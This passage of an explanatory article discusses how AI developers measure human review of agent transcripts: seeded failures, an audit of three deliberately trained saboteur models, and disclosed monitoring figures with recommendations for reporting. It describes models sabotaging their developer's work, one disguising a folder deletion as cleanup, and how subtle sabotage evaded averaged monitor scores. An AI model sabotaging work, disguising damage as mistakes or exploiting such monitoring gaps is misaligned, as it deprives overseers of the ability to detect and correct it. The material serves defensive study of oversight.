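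Seeds take up reading time only if they reach a reviewer. A team that reads 50 transcripts a week could insert three seeds a week and have 30 results in ten weeks, using at most 6% of its reads. Someone outside the review team should keep the list of seeds, so that the developer can remove them from its counts and call off any urgent response to an invented incident.

### An audit of three saboteurs

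Developers can plant whole models as well as single transcripts. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used planted models to test Anthropic's method for auditing new models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew the company's internal systems and trained three variants of it to sabotage Anthropic's work. The controls were the original version and a fourth, harmless variant.

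An automated agent tested the five models in situations based on about 700 starting instructions. It produced about 2,100 transcripts, scored them for various kinds of bad behaviour, and wrote a summary report on each model. Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

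On its own, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs, a model trained on deliberately flagrant sabotage. The other two were trained on examples meant to be subtle. The summary reports on them didn't identify them as saboteurs, and their average scores were no worse than the harmless models'. Yet in one transcript, a model reasoned openly about its hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic.

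Such behaviour nearly always showed up in the scores and summaries of individual transcripts, but dilution hid it when the agent combined thousands of them. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 9 on a ten-point scale and the rest average 2, the overall average is still below 2.07. All five models also behaved erratically in other ways, which made the sabotage harder to spot. Bowman found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including those that scored highest for unprompted bizarre behaviour.

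A program could have sorted the transcripts by score just as well, but Bowman's judgement was needed to decide whether the worst ones showed sabotage or just the erratic behaviour common to all five models. A reviewer with limited time should start with the highest-scoring transcripts, regardless of the average score.

The audit was easier than a real one might be, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, and they also sabotaged some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice. It was harder in another respect, because the harmless models in the test misbehave much more than Anthropic's released models do. Compared with the released models, all three saboteurs would have stood out by their average scores. The sample was also very small. Finding three out of three shows only that sensitivity is at least about 37%, at 95% confidence.

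### When seeds are easier than real failures

A seeding test measures what share of the seeds reviewers find, and real failures may be harder to find. Suppose the stock contains ten real failures, and reviewers find 95% of the seeds but only six of the real failures. They divide six by 0.95 and estimate that the stock contains about 6.3 real failures.

Seeds tend to be too easy to catch because someone has to write them, usually by telling a model to misbehave. The model may then mention its secret task, or do damage more openly than an agent trying to avoid attention would. Old incidents look more realistic, but they include only failures that somebody found. The best are ones that the review missed and that were discovered another way, such as through a user complaint.

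Developers can at least grade their seeds by difficulty and report the results for each grade. If reviewers find all ten easy seeds, seven of ten medium ones and two of ten hard ones, the overall figure of 63% depends mostly on how many seeds of each grade the developer made.

Failures defined by intent raise another problem, because the same actions can be sabotage or a mistake. To produce training examples for the saboteurs, Treutlein and colleagues instructed a model to do damage. In one example, it deleted a folder of test data and described the command as cleaning up. The researchers then removed the instructions and the model's reasoning. The remaining record could have come from a careless agent, so a reviewer could read it correctly and still label it a mistake.

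Their own measurements had the same problem. A model checking for flaws that could indicate sabotage also found some in the harmless models' work. A stricter standard, which required either an open statement of intent or destruction that no mistake could explain, never flagged the harmless models. But that standard also leaves out the cases a careful saboteur would produce.

A failure is easier to define by what the agent did, such as deleting files without permission, than by its motive. Reviewers can then agree on whether a seed is a failure, and a person can investigate the motive afterwards. This definition doesn't help with sabotage that consists only of slightly poor work, because no single transcript may contain anything a reviewer should flag.

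### What developers disclose

Published figures show how little of this monitoring reaches people. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, and that each week people review about 50 of the roughly 100,000 flagged. AI agents often review the flagged transcripts first. OpenAI's figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding runs get further review, or one to ten in every 100,000.

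A monitor's sensitivity means little if later stages discard most of what it flags. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic has reported catch rates above 80%. If the company chose the 50 flags people read each week at random from 100,000, a failure would have about a 0.04% chance of being flagged and reaching a person. The real chance is surely much higher because automated stages pick out the most suspicious flags, but how much higher depends on how well those stages work. According to the same paper, Anthropic says it hasn't extensively evaluated its summaries or its human review, and that it occasionally changes its filters without checking how many failures the changed filters discard.

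This gap is the main complaint in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. GovAI knows of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything about their offline monitoring. Both test it with synthetic attacks, which are seeded failures written to look like the work of an AI system trying to do harm. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these attacks, but not how often the attacks pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. The same bias makes overlap estimates too low.

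GovAI recommends that companies:

1. report what fraction of model outputs they monitor, for each type of use;
2. report what fraction of synthetic attacks their monitoring sends to human review;
3. report what fraction of those attacks the reviewers then escalate;
4. report how much time passes between an attack and its detection;
5. make the synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks they might face.

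Multiplying the second and third figures gives the end-to-end sensitivity. Anthropic's disclosed counts of flags and human reads don't reveal it, because they show how much people read, not how many failures the review process misses.

The first and fourth recommendations address problems that Anthropic has since described in its own work. The company says that before the break-ins of 2026 came to light, it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact. The April incident took about three months to detect, but Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it began its review. Faster review would therefore have helped far more than a faster response.

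Companies that follow these recommendations should also publish how many attacks they used and what kinds. Finding 30 out of 30 attacks supports a sensitivity of about 90%, and finding 300 out of 300 supports 99%, but a report would show both as 100%.
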